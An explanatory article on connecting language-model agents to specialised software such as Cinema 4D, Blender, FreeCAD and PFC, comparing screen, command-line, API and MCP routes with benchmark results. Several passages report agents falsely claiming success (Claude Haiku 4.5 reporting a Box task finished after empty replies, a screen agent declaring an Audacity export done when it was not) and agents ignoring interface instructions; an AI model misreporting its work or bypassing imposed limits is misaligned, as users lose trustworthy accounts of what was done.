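# Grounding language-model agents in domain tools: documentation, live state and verification loops

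## What it means to ground an agent in its tools

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. On each pass, the model outputs a request for an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result. Engineers, scientists and artists now use such agents to operate specialised software, such as CAD packages, chip-design suites, physics simulators and 3D animation programs. The model can generally write code and follow instructions, but its knowledge of any one program's commands is unreliable, and it contains no information about the file that is open. Grounding the agent means making up for these gaps with sources outside the model: documentation it can search, queries that return what the project currently contains, and measurements that show what an edit did.

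### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which names an action and gives its arguments. For example, the arguments for the "shell" tool include the command to run and a time limit. The agent runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

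A language model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. According to Han, Uzuoka and Ueda (2026) in *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations*, a tool's declaration contains a name, a description of the action, the parameters, and a description of each parameter. Apart from its training, the model has little other information for deciding which tool to call and how, so a vague declaration makes wrong calls more likely.

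Each round makes the prompt longer, and the model's context window limits how long it can get. A model reads and writes text as tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the context window is the most tokens it can handle in one query, input and output combined. When a Codex conversation passes a set threshold, the agent compacts it by replacing the full history with a shorter list of items, then continues working. The limit matters early with specialised software, because a complete manual or a full listing of every part in a large assembly may not fit. Whatever does fit leaves less room for the rest of the job, so someone has to decide which pages and numbers to give the model.

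### Four ways into a program

Domain software is made for one line of work. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of 146 tasks in scientific programs, covers ChemDraw for drawing molecules, QuPath for pathology slides, OpenFOAM for fluid flow, QGIS for maps and Praat for recorded speech, among others. The work ends in an artifact, such as a molecular structure, a plot or a marked-up image, that an expert can check. An agent can use these programs in several ways, and the choice can change how well it performs.

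The graphical user interface (GUI) is the one most people know, with windows, menus and buttons operated by mouse and keyboard. An agent using one receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as a right-click at the point 300 pixels across and 540 down. It can in principle reach whatever a person can, but it has to work out from a picture what the program contains.

At a command-line interface (CLI), the user types text commands and reads text back. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers that people often confuse: the terminal carries text, the shell interprets the commands, and a command-line tool is a program the shell starts. The reply may include output, error messages and an exit code, a number that signals success or failure. A language model can take in all of this directly as text.

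An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that a program offers to other programs. Cinema 4D, Maxon's 3D modelling and animation package, has a Python API that a script can use to render a scene or read the numbers attached to an object. The script gets data back, so it doesn't have to interpret a picture.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for offering tools to agents, and it is usually built on top of one of the other routes. The agent contains a client, and the software it uses has a server, a small program that offers the tools. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) sets the order of messages. The client asks for the list of tools, the model picks one, the client sends the call, and the server returns the result. Han and colleagues explain that before MCP, developers had to rewrite a tool made for one company's models to use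 it with another's. MCP standardizes the exchange of messages but not which tools a server should have, and designers have chosen very differently. Han and colleagues count 76 tools in one server for the physics package COMSOL and 19 in another for PLAXIS 3D, which engineers use to model soil and tunnels.

### Why memory is not enough

Public training text contains an enormous amount of ordinary Python but much less of the command language of a simulator that only a few specialists use. Han and colleagues, who connected agents to engines that simulate sand grain by grain, say an agent may misremember the syntax because it is rare in the training data. An invented command can look as plausible as a real one, and the model may not detect that it is guessing.

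Commands also change between versions. Maxon's *SDK Change Notes for Cinema 4D S26.0* describe a small example. In release R25, a Python script accessed the program's asset store through a separate frameworks module; from S26, it could access the same object directly. The old form still worked in S26, so a model could safely use it there, but the direct form would not work in R25. A model may well have learned both forms, but it cannot tell from memory which release the user has installed. Other Maxon release notes list entirely new classes, including one for nearest-neighbour searches. A model cannot recall such a class if its training data predate it.

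More training helps with both of these problems but not with the third, because no training data contains the current state of the open project. A user may have drawn the part last week and changed it this morning. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) reports that a model without tools infers the missing state, and that the user can lose hours acting on a wrong guess.

*OSWorld-Science* describes this predicament using a version of a standard notation. The state *s* is everything true of the program at a given moment, including the loaded data, the internal settings, the intermediate results and the files on disk. The agent receives only an observation *o*, which is a function of the state, *o* = Ω(*s*). It chooses an action *a* based on the goal and the history of observations and actions so far, and the program moves to a new state *s*′ = T(*s*, *a*). The agent then receives a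 new observation, and the cycle repeats.

Ω can leave out details of the state that the agent needs. A screenshot of a medical scan shows a grey slice of the body but may not show the coordinates of a point in the volume or the matrix that aligns two scans. Two different states can therefore produce the same observation. Suppose a hole sits 18.5 mm from the edge of a plate in one file and 18.6 mm in another, and the two look identical on the screen. An agent with the same goal and history in both cases has no basis for treating them differently, however capable its model is, and an edit that is right for one will be wrong for the other.

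Documentation gives the agent knowledge of T, or what a command will do. Querying the live state reveals part of *s* that the agent could not otherwise see. Measuring after the edit reveals part of *s*′, so the agent can compare what happened with what it intended.

### Moving a hole by 2 mm

In an invented example, the drawing attached to a job puts the centre of a bolt hole 20 mm from the left edge of a steel bracket. A user asks an agent to move the hole 2 mm to the right.

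The model partly recalls a command for setting a hole's position and treats its argument as a shift, so it would enter 2. Before acting, the agent searches the manual for the installed version and finds that the command exists but takes the hole's new distance from the edge, in millimetres.

Next the agent queries the open project for the hole's current position and gets 18.5 mm. The drawing still shows 20 mm because a colleague moved the hole that morning without updating the drawing. The user wants the hole moved 2 mm from where it is now, so the agent sends the command with a target of 20.5 mm. The program accepts it without an error.

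The agent then measures the distance from the edge to the centre of the hole and gets 18.5 mm, so the hole has not moved. It returns to the manual and finds that the program stores a new dimension at once but redraws the part only after a separate rebuild command. It sends that command, measures again, gets 20.5 mm, and tells the user the job is done.

Removing any one of the three supports causes a different error in the bracket. Without the manual, the agent enters 2 and the hole lands 2 mm from the edge, perhaps partly off the metal. Without the query, it adds 2 to the figure in the drawing and the hole ends up at 22 mm, a move of 3.5 mm. Without the measurement, the hole stays at 18.5 mm but the user gets a message that it has moved. Even with all three, the agent has checked only one distance, so if the bracket bolts to a second part, the holes may no longer line up.

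Engineers have long worked in much this way. Han and colleagues describe how a person builds a simulation without AI. The modeler looks up a command in the manual, tries it in the console, checks the picture and the printed numbers, adjusts, and starts the full run only when every command does what it should. A chatbot can write the commands, but the modeler still has to copy them into the program and copy the errors back. An agent can work with the program directly, provided somebody has built tools that let it inspect the results as well as run commands.

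### From ReAct to built-in servers

In 2022, a common way to improve a language model's answers was to have it reason step by step in text first. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, objected that such reasoning was "not grounded in the external world". Their method had the model alternate between writing thoughts and taking actions, and added each action's result to the text. For questions of fact, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer.

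ReAct's results were mixed. Yao and colleagues read 200 sampled attempts at HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and for none under ReAct. But the search returned nothing useful in 23% of ReAct's failures, and the reasoning went wrong in 47%, sometimes because the model kept repeating the same step. Overall, ReAct answered slightly fewer HotpotQA questions correctly than reasoning alone, 27.4% against 29.4%. It did better on Fever, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, scoring 60.9% against 56.3%. Looking things up removed one kind of error but introduced others, and it helped only when the search found the right passage.

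ReAct also did well in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributes the gains to the worked examples in the prompt, which closely resembled the test tasks, and finds that changes as slight as swapping in synonyms disrupted performance. This is a serious objection to the claim that alternating thought and action makes a model a better planner. It mostly doesn't affect the case for looking up facts, which is the part that matters for operating software.

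SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2024, shifted attention from the prompt to the tools. Bin and colleagues recount that it replaced unrestricted use of the command line with a small set of actions for searching, editing and running code, designed for a model. This is called an agent-computer interface. The idea is that programs have interfaces made for people, and a model is a different kind of user with its own needs.

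MCP followed on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as one open standard to replace a separate connector for every data source. Willison (2024) described the first working version, in which Anthropic's desktop app started each server as a process on the user's machine and exchanged messages with it. The ready-made servers were for office and programming systems such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Servers for engineering and design programs came later, often from outside developers. Claude Marketplaces' *mcp-cinema4d*, a community project, links agents to a running copy of Cinema 4D.

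That project's page now sends most users elsewhere, because Maxon built a server into the program in September 2026. Version 2026.4 of Cinema 4D lets an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT work in the artist's own scene, mostly on chores like sorting hundreds of imported objects into a sensible hierarchy. The server is off until the user turns it on, and according to Moltenbrey (2026), in *MCP*, the user chooses which of 15 groups of tools the assistant may use. Every action goes through Cinema 4D's own API, so the result is ordinary scene data that the artist can edit. Stout, in *Cinema 4D MCP server*, adds that users control whether the assistant may run Python code, and that the undo history itemizes each batch of changes. A log on the user's machine records the commands.

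*Every 3D artist should have an AI assistant, Maxon says* (Foley, 2026) reports that Maxon went further in November by launching monthly "agentic licences". Maxon says each licence lets an agent run its own copy of the program without a graphical interface, on the same computer or a remote one, while the artist works in another copy. An undo history and a log make it easier to see what an agent did and reverse it, but they do not establish that the scene is right. Maxon leaves that to the artist, who opens the finished project, reviews it and tells the agent what to change.

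## Acting through the screen, commands or an API

Suppose a user wants a cube with bevelled edges in Blender, a free 3D modelling program. A person would add the cube from a menu and type in a width for the bevel. An agent can simulate those clicks and keystrokes, enter a command, or give Blender a short Python script. All three methods can produce the same cube, but they differ in what the model has to get right, how long the job takes, and which of the program's functions the agent can reach.

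### How an action reaches the program

In *OSWorld-Science*, the model receives the current screenshot, the last five screenshots and its replies to them. It answers with a few lines of Python that move the mouse, click or press keys. The harness runs those lines on a virtual machine, where the operating system passes a click to the program, which finds the control under that point and runs the function attached to it. The harness waits one second after running the code, then captures the screen again. The model has to find the right control, estimate its coordinates and notice whether a dialog box has opened in front of it.

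A typed command needs no screen coordinates, and its output is already text. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two routes on one task, deleting a video from the Movies folder of an Android phone. The screen agent took seven steps to open the Files app, work through a menu, enter the folder, search for the video and confirm the deletion. The command-line agent took three steps, listing the folder, removing the file, and listing the folder again to check that the file was gone.

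A script sent through an API runs inside the program's engine. Blender's Python module, bpy, exposes the same objects, operations and render settings as its windows and menus. A script can repeat an operation over a thousand objects or calculate one dimension from another, which would be slow with a mouse. But the model has to get the function names right. The routes can also be combined, so that a typed command generates a script and the program's engine runs it.

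### The contract behind a command-line wrapper

Many desktop programs have no command line, or have one that covers only a few of their functions. *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) describes a method for generating a command line for such programs. The builder finds the engine behind the graphical interface, the program's project file format and any existing scripting functions, then writes typed commands on top of them. The CLI-Anything catalogue holds 65 of these command sets, for programs including FreeCAD, GIMP and LibreOffice. Yang and colleagues call each set a harness, although it wraps the program rather than the model.

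They describe the wrapper as a contract with six parts, *H* = (*S*, *C*, *I*, *R*, *V*, *D*). *S* is the state that persists between commands, including the project file, a session file recording which project is open, the edit history, and any of the program's own files needed to reopen the work. In a GUI, much of this is held in the current selection or the front window. The wrapper writes it to disk so that a later command can continue from the same place.

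*C* is the vocabulary of commands, organized around concepts the program's users think in, such as layers in an image editor or tracks in an audio editor. A command that fails should return an error the agent can act on. *I* is the set of inspection commands, which report the project's status, contents and history in JSON, a text format that both programs and language models can read.

*R* is the step from project to finished output, such as a rendered image or an exported document. Yang and colleagues require the real program to do this work because fonts, lights, filters and geometry often come out differently in a simplified Python copy, even though a copy would be easier to run. *V* is verification, which covers tests of the commands and checks on the files they produce. The GIMP wrapper, for instance, raises an error if an export creates no file. *D* is discovery, which consists of a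 registry entry, installation instructions, and a text file for agents that lists the commands and how to use them.

*S* and *C* differ between programs, but an agent that has learned to work with one wrapper can expect the same general arrangement in another. The contract also shows when a wrapper will not work. The agent still needs the screen if the program's state is unreadable, if its functions are available only through menus, if it can render only in an open window, or if the result is visible only as pixels. A builder can sometimes get around these limits by adding code inside the running program, as Yang and colleagues did for a card game.

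Their own evaluation consists mostly of counts of wrappers and recorded demonstrations. It shows that people can build these wrappers for many kinds of program, but not how often agents succeed with them.

### From a command to a Blender render

Blender saves scenes in a binary file that a language model cannot usefully read or compare with an earlier version, so the wrapper keeps its working copy in JSON. To add a cube, the agent runs `object add cube --name Body --location 0,0,0`, and the wrapper adds an entry to the JSON file. Another command attaches a bevel with a width of 0.08 and three segments, but Blender has not yet carried out either step.

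The wrapper checks each edit against what Blender allows. It covers eight types of modifier, which are operations that alter an object's shape without replacing it, and lists the parameters and permitted ranges for each. A bad bevel value, for example, can fail at this check with an error about the bevel, instead of causing an obscure failure later.

When the agent asks for an image, the wrapper turns the entire JSON scene into one Python script. The script clears Blender's default scene, sets the units and frame range, creates the materials and shapes, links child objects to their parents, and attaches the modifiers. It then adds cameras, lights and animation, and ends with a call to render. The wrapper finds the installed copy of Blender and runs the script in it without opening a window. Afterwards it checks the exit code, looks for the image file, and gives the agent the file's format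 and size and the Blender version.

This arrangement reduces how much the model has to remember. For example, one of Blender's render engines is called BLENDER_EEVEE in version 4.0 and BLENDER_EEVEE_NEXT in some newer builds. The wrapper picks the right name, so the agent can use the same command in either version.

However, the script can contain only what the JSON scene can represent. The wrapper offers 53 public commands, and Blender has far more functions. An agent that needs one of the others can't use it through the wrapper, even though a person could find it in a Blender menu.

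### The same 440 tasks by screen and by command

In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of interface matters by giving screen-based and command-line agents the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. For each task, both agents had the same instruction, starting state and automatic grader. The instruction described the result but not the steps, and the grader inspected the final files and settings, not how the agent had produced them. An agent passed a task only if it passed every check.

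The screen agents could only click, drag, scroll and type in the visible program. The command-line agents had to make every change through CLI-Anything wrappers, though they could use the shell to find commands and look at files. Neither group could write code to edit the project file. These restrictions make the comparison cleaner but less like ordinary use, where an agent would take whichever route worked.

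The best screen agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks, compared with 48.2% for the best command-line agent, Codex running GPT-5.5. The command-line agent took 188 seconds per task on average, and the screen agent took 456.

These two figures come from different models, and the stronger model had the lower score. The gap is wider where Zhou and colleagues tested the same model by both routes. GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% by screen and 24.3% by command, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 49.1% and 25.2%, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.9% and 24.3%.

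The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed for some of these kinds. Its last column comes from a further experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues had the missing commands added.

| Kind of work | Programs | Screen (GPT-5.4) | Original commands (GPT-5.5) | Repaired commands (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game development | Godot 4 | 84.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
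| CAD and 3D | FreeCAD, CloudCompare | 46.9 | 67.3 | 73.5 |
| Visual design | GIMP, Krita, draw.io | 47.1 | 54.9 | 66.7 |
| Knowledge | Obsidian, Zotero | 42.9 | 22.4 | 81.6 |
| Graphics debugging | RenderDoc | 51.2 | 9.8 | 48.8 |
| Spreadsheets | LibreOffice Calc | 61.1 | 47.2 | 41.7 |
| Web | Chrome | 88.2 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| All 440 tasks | | 59.1 | 48.2 | 69.3 |

Commands can work better than the screen even for visual design, when the drawing is essentially a list of objects and connections. One task asked for a four-page diagram in draw.io with named pages, labelled boxes and a few connecting lines. All the command-line agents passed by adding these elements directly. All the screen agents failed, and in the runs that Zhou and colleagues inspected, they ran out of steps with only part of the diagram drawn.

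The opposite happened when agents had to add four chapter labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity. Every screen agent passed by using the program's ordinary label track, while every command-line agent failed because the wrapper had no reliable way to put labels into the saved project.

### Missing commands and missed steps

Zhou and colleagues measured how common this sort of gap was. For each check that the graders could make in each program, they compared the grader's code with the wrapper's code and documentation. A check counted as covered only if the wrapper could reliably produce the final state that the check required, so a command with a promising name was not enough. By this standard, the original wrappers covered 37.6% of the checks.

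The coverage figure describes the wrappers and doesn't directly measure how many tasks an agent will pass. The agent's 48.2% pass rate is higher than the coverage figure, even though passing a task requires passing every check. This is probably because coverage counts each possible check in a program once, while the tasks may use common operations more often. A command that works only some of the time also counts as uncovered, but an agent may still complete a task with it.

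Codex then repaired the wrappers until they covered every check, with people reviewing each phase. The command-line agent's pass rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. Zhou and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because the repairs used the graders' code. A developer who did not know what the tests would check would probably leave out some of those commands, and the repaired commands may not help with other tasks. A better model might still score higher with the same commands, so the figure isn't a limit on command-line agents in general.

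Even with full coverage, the agent failed almost a third of the tasks. It still had to choose the right commands and combine them correctly. The repairs made no difference on web tasks. The pass rate on spreadsheets fell slightly, but the drop was only two tasks in a small group and could easily be chance.

Zhou and colleagues read 80 failed runs from the best agent of each kind and assigned each run one main cause. For the command-line agent, the cause in 75 of the 80 was a command that was missing or did not work as documented. One task asked the agent to change the labels of four objects in a FreeCAD file. The wrapper tried to read the file as if it were in its own JSON format, and crashed. The agent found no other command for the job and gave up. Keeping a separate working copy has this weakness because users' existing projects are in the program's format.

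Other errors occurred because the agent lacked information that a GUI would have supplied. When a person adds a sphere in FreeCAD, the program gives it the internal name "Sphere", and the person can then change the visible label. The command-line agent was asked for a sphere labelled "Planet" and made one whose internal name was also "Planet", so the grader could not find the expected object. A user might never notice, but a script that refers to the sphere by its usual internal name would break. In another task, the wrapper gave no access to Audacity's preferences, so the agent guessed which setting controlled the default sample format and changed a plausible but wrong one.

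The screen agent had the functions available but failed to use them correctly. In 49 of its 80 failures it got the sequence of steps wrong, for example by skipping a confirmation or stopping too early, and in the other 31 it could not find the right menu or control. These causes overlap, since an agent that doesn't know the procedure will also have trouble finding the menu. In one run the agent correctly placed three labels in Audacity, opened the export dialog and declared the job finished, although the text file had not been exported.

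Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for 176 tasks to spell out the menus, dialogs and order of actions. The screen agent's average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but its pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or by one task. Even when given the steps, the agent had to hit the right controls and keep track of where it was through a long series of screens.

### Why other studies favour a different route

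Zhou and colleagues adapted their tasks from *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a larger collection of 1,000 tasks in 33 programs. Each task comes with code that checks the resulting files and settings. This code is fairly reliable, agreeing with human graders on 113 of 120 runs, while a language model judging from the screenshots and the record of actions agreed on 95. Small errors, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell, are easy to miss in a screenshot.

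Wei and colleagues also compared screen and command-line control, on 343 tasks in 14 programs that they considered workable from a command line. GPT-5.4 passed 75.2% of the tasks by screen, but they did not test it by command line, so the fair comparison is between two agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The screen agent passed 73.0% and the command-line agent 67.2%, a gap of about six points. Zhou and colleagues found a gap of 24 points for the same model. The command-line agent also finished faster, in 141 seconds on average against 622 for the screen agent.

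Two changes probably account for most of the difference. Wei and colleagues had removed the programs least suited to commands, and they let the command-line agent write Bash and Python as well as use the CLI-Anything wrappers. If a wrapper lacked a function, the agent could try to edit the file directly. Between the two studies, Sonnet 4.6 gained 24 points when using the screen and 42 when using commands. The screen agent's gain suggests that the 343 tasks were easier, and the command-line agent's extra 18 points are about what one would expect if being able to write code made up for missing commands. But the studies differ in too many ways to separate the two effects exactly.

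Gu and colleagues found that command-line agents did better than screen agents on phone tasks. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, passed 71.8% of the tasks in AndroidWorld and 51.9% in MobileWorld, two existing test sets. The best screen agent they could run themselves scored 69.3% and 43.2%. This is weak evidence about which route works better, because Opus 4.7 is one of the leading commercial models and the screen agents ran on much smaller models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. With the weakest model they tried, the command-line scores fell to 55.2% and 16.8%. The developers of another screen agent report 77.6% on AndroidWorld, but Gu and colleagues could not reproduce the result without its evaluation code.

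The phone study is more useful for showing how the choice of tasks affects the results. Working with a language model, Gu and colleagues found command-line solutions for 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks and 101 of the 117 in MobileWorld, and three outside professionals reviewed each one. Most of the remaining tasks involved actions such as taking a photo, drawing freehand or copying text from a picture of a receipt. Gu and colleagues then wrote 45 kinds of task meant to favour commands, such as deleting every installer file in a folder or listing all expenses above the average. Command-line agents passed 61% to 69% of these, and screen agents 22% to 33%. The tasks are reasonable because people do want these things done, but a test made up of them will favour the command line, just as a test made up of photo and drawing tasks would favour the screen.

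The way developers package commands matters too. Gu and colleagues gave some agents four simple tools for searching, reading and writing files and querying databases, all of which the agents could already do with raw shell commands. The tools raised the success rate of GPT-5.3 Codex by 12 and 14 points in two harnesses, partly because the model had been mishandling quotation marks in its commands. The other models' rates changed by 1.4 points or less.

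*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, November 2026) compares the most closely matched interfaces. Aggarwal and Welleck built the software for four tasks and gave it both a GUI and a text API, with the same operations available in each. In two tasks an agent finds its way through a building, and in the other two it marks out objects in a 3D scan or a video. They tested the same model, a version of Google's Gemini Flash, with both interfaces. Its GUI and API scores were within four points of each other on all four tasks, and the GUI score was higher on two.

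This fits well with the results of repairing the wrappers. Much of the difference between the two routes goes away when both offer the same functions. Screens and APIs may still differ for ordinary software, because Aggarwal and Welleck designed their GUIs for these tasks, with few controls, whereas an agent in FreeCAD has to find its way through the menus of a program built for human engineers.

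A newer model can also raise the score. On the same tasks with the same incomplete wrappers, Codex passed 24.3% running GPT-5.4 and 48.2% running GPT-5.5, so missing commands can't fully explain a low score. Screen agents have improved too. Aggarwal and Welleck cite earlier work in which the gap between GUI-only and API-assisted agents narrowed from one generation of Claude to the next, and another test in which the strongest agents did at least as well by GUI.

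None of these studies identifies a route that is best in general. For a particular program, the practical course is to list the operations the job needs and test whether the commands or the API can perform them. If they can, the agent will usually work faster using them. If some operations are missing, the agent needs either new commands or access to the screen for those steps.

### The cost of a tool list

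When a harness offers commands through MCP, it usually resends the descriptions of all the available tools with every request, because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. With a plain command line, the harness describes only the shell in each request and relies on the model to use programs without descriptions. Estimates of MCP's token use range from 3 to 35 times that of the command line.

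Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, tested this on one GitHub task. The agent had to find a reported issue, create a branch, apply a fix, commit it, open a pull request, and count the files in a folder. They ran it with seven harnesses and five models, using either GitHub's MCP server, which has 44 tools, or only a command line. They then checked the repository to see what the agent had actually done.

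For 13 combinations of harness and model, the agent completed the job through both MCP and the command line. The MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line run, with a median ratio of 0.93. Token counts typically varied by a factor of 1.5 between identical runs, so most of the 13 ratios don't show a clear difference between the two methods. The choice of harness affected token use much more. The median completed run used 14,660 input tokens in the leanest harness and 288,808 in the heaviest, almost 20 times as many.

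MCP may use fewer tokens if the harness doesn't send every tool description with each request. A harness called Hermes sent seven and let the model look up the others as needed. Its completed MCP runs used about a third as many tokens as those of the harnesses that sent all 44. But Hermes was the only harness that worked this way, so some other feature of it could be responsible.

Three in 19 MCP runs failed, as did three in 19 command-line runs. The failed runs accounted for 12.9% of spending on MCP runs and 2.2% of spending on command-line runs. With so few failures, a single expensive run can change these percentages a lot.

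Agents also did not always use the interface they were given. In an earlier experiment with the MCP server attached, only 6 of 21 runs used its tools exclusively, and another 6 did the whole job from the shell. Telling the agent which interface to use made little difference, but removing the login details for the alternative worked better. Zhou and colleagues imposed the restrictions in their 440-task comparison through the prompt, so some command-line agents may have edited files directly despite the instructions. If so, the scores overstate how much the wrappers helped.

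The GitHub result does not carry over easily to specialised software. GitHub has a mature command-line program that appears throughout models' training data, so an agent can manage without tool descriptions. An agent using a little-known simulator would depend on those descriptions much more.

### Results on scientific software

*OSWorld-Science* tests 12 models that control a whole desktop by mouse and keyboard and, in 122 of the 146 tasks, can also use a command line. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest mean score, 73.7%, and cost about $6.50 per task. Claude Opus 5 followed with 57.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 57.4%. These scores include partial credit, so they are higher than the share of tasks the models completed.

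Scores varied widely by field. Fable 5.1 scored about 96% in biology but 44% in chemistry, which was the best chemistry result. Eight of the models scored about 6% or less in chemistry. Statistics was much easier, with scores from about 66% to 97%, and one of the cheapest models reached 88% for about six cents a task.

The benchmark's developers also analyzed 1,530 runs from all 12 models, in every field but biology. Of these, 402 (26.3%) received full credit. Among the 1,100 failures the developers could classify, 667 ended without the file or other result that the grader needed, 400 delivered the wrong content, and 33 delivered an invalid file. Of the 667 runs with no result, 613 failed because they used up their budget, usually 100 steps. Most of these agents were still working at that point rather than repeating themselves, and only 15% repeated at least 30% of their replies.

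Seeing more past screenshots may help with this. On 23 tasks in QuPath, the pathology program, Opus 5 scored 35.2% when it could see only the latest screenshot and 57.0% when it could see the last ten, with fewer than half as many steps. However, each setting had only one run per task, and neither score differed significantly from the 44.1% that Opus 5 got with the default of five screenshots.

The mix of clicks and commands depended mainly on the program. Mouse actions appeared in 29% of steps in the fluid-flow program OpenFOAM and 90% in the speech program Praat. On a given task, runs that earned full credit used a larger share of commands than other runs, by a median of 11 percentage points, but this difference disappeared among runs by the same model in the same field. After accounting for the model and the task, neither the share of clicks nor the share of commands predicted success.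 Stronger models tend to use the command line more, but there is no sign here that making a weaker model do so would bring it up to their level.

Two chemistry runs by Opus 5, each about 70 steps long, show how an agent can use commands competently and still fail. In the first, the agent had to extract 17 related molecules from a table in a scientific paper. It encoded their shared structure once, added the part that varied, and checked the results with chemistry software and against the table and its footnotes. All 17 were correct. In the second, it had to reconstruct a large ring-shaped molecule from a drawing, and it misread the three-dimensional arrangement at one point in the molecule. It then checked its structure only by converting it between file formats and recalculating the formula. The conversions preserved the mistake, and the formula was right because the atoms and bonds were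 right. Neither check compared the structure with the drawing, so the agent missed the mistake and scored zero.

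## Searching the manual

An agent that can send commands to a program still has to know which commands exist, what arguments they take and what they do. Most of this is in the manual, but manuals can be very long. The command reference for PFC, commercial software that simulates sand and rock as thousands of separate grains, is 241,283 tokens long. Developers can turn every command into a tool, paste the manual into the prompt, retrieve passages that resemble the question, or let the agent search and browse the manual on its own.

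### What each method costs

If every command is turned into a tool, the software can check each call against the tool's declaration before running it, so a misspelt argument never reaches the program. But all the declarations go into the context window. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, counts 2,594 functions in its API and estimates that declaring them all would take about 1,170,000 tokens. Listing only the required parameters would still take about 244,000.

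A long list also makes it harder for the model to choose. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude gets significantly worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50, and PFC has thousands of commands. One solution, which the Hermes harness used on the GitHub task, is to make the declarations searchable. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a set-up with more than 50 tools that used about 77,000 tokens before any work began. When the model started with only a search tool and loaded three to five declarations as it needed them, the total fell to about 8,700. In Anthropic's internal tests, this raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4, and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the stronger Opus 4.5.

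Cloudflare's *Code Mode* reduces the list to two tools, one for searching the API and one for running code that calls it. Their declarations take about 1,000 tokens regardless of how many functions the API has, though search results add to that.

Pasting the text into the prompt works for a short manual. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 office tasks, such as filing documents in Box or scheduling meetings in Google Calendar, using copies of four companies' APIs. The prompt took about 400 tokens without documentation, 3,200 to 10,000 with the pages for the right API, and about 22,300 with the pages for all four. The right pages raised the share of tasks passed by 7.0 percentage points, and the full set raised it by 6.8. A score that gave partial credit rose by only 2.4 and 0.2 points, and neither gain was clearly different from zero. On tasks in Linear,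 a project tracker, this score rose by 1.7 points with Linear's own pages but fell by 4.0 with all four sets. The unrelated pages may have distracted the models, although the effect varied widely between models.

Documentation helped most when it contained information that was new to the models. Box released functions for "hubs", which are shared collections of files, in July 2025, after most of the models' training data ended. Box's documentation raised scores by 19.0 points on hub tasks and by 3.4 points on other Box tasks. In one run without the documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to build a hub using a different feature, got empty replies and reported that it had finished.

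Documentation seems to add little when the agent can get the same information elsewhere. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent that could read the source code solved 33 of 58 programming tasks with no documentation, 30 with retrieved passages and 29 with a compact description. These differences could easily be due to chance. An agent using closed commercial software has no source code to read, so it depends much more on the manual.

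Retrieval by similarity of meaning avoids loading the whole manual. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system converts the question in the same way and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Ten passages of 512 tokens each would add about 5,000 tokens to the model's context. This method can find a passage about velocity when the user asks about speed, but it needs a second model and a database of vectors.

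Keyword search needs neither. Its main weakness is that it misses passages worded differently from the query, but this matters less when an agent is searching, because an agent that finds nothing for "speed" can try "velocity". Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, tested keyword search on research questions that take many searches to answer. With GPT-5 and keyword search, an existing system answered 58.3% correctly. Their system reached 74.6% with the same model, after they tuned the search formula and retrieved more results. With GPT-5.5 it reached 83.1%, the highest score of any system they compared. Software manuals are a different kind of text, so these results are only indirect evidence about searching them.

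### Two documentation tools for PFC and YADE

Han and colleagues chose keyword search for their server, which connects agents to PFC and to YADE, an open-source program of the same kind. The server has two documentation tools. The query tool takes keywords and returns a ranked list of commands, with the syntax, a one-line description and the path of each. The browse tool lists the categories, such as ball, wall and contact, when called without a path. Given the path of a category, it lists the commands in that category, and given the path of a command, it returns the full entry, including the accepted keywords, examples and notes.

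Han and colleagues measured both routes on the same task, finding out how to set the velocity of one ball in PFC. In the first, the agent searches for "ball velocity" and gets ten matches. The top match is `ball attribute`, whose description includes setting ball attributes, followed by `ball fix` and `ball free`. The agent opens the first entry and finds what it needs. The lookup takes 3,381 tokens, or 1.40% of the manual.

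In the second, the agent starts from the list of categories and guesses that there is a command at the path `ball velocity`. There isn't, so the tool returns the names of the twenty commands under `ball`. The agent picks `ball property`, which sounds right, but that entry covers contact models, the rules for how touching grains push on each other. It goes back to the list and opens `ball attribute`. This lookup takes 4,291 tokens, or 1.78% of the manual. Despite two wrong guesses, it uses only 910 more tokens than the direct search, largely because the tool returns a list of valid commands when the path is wrong.

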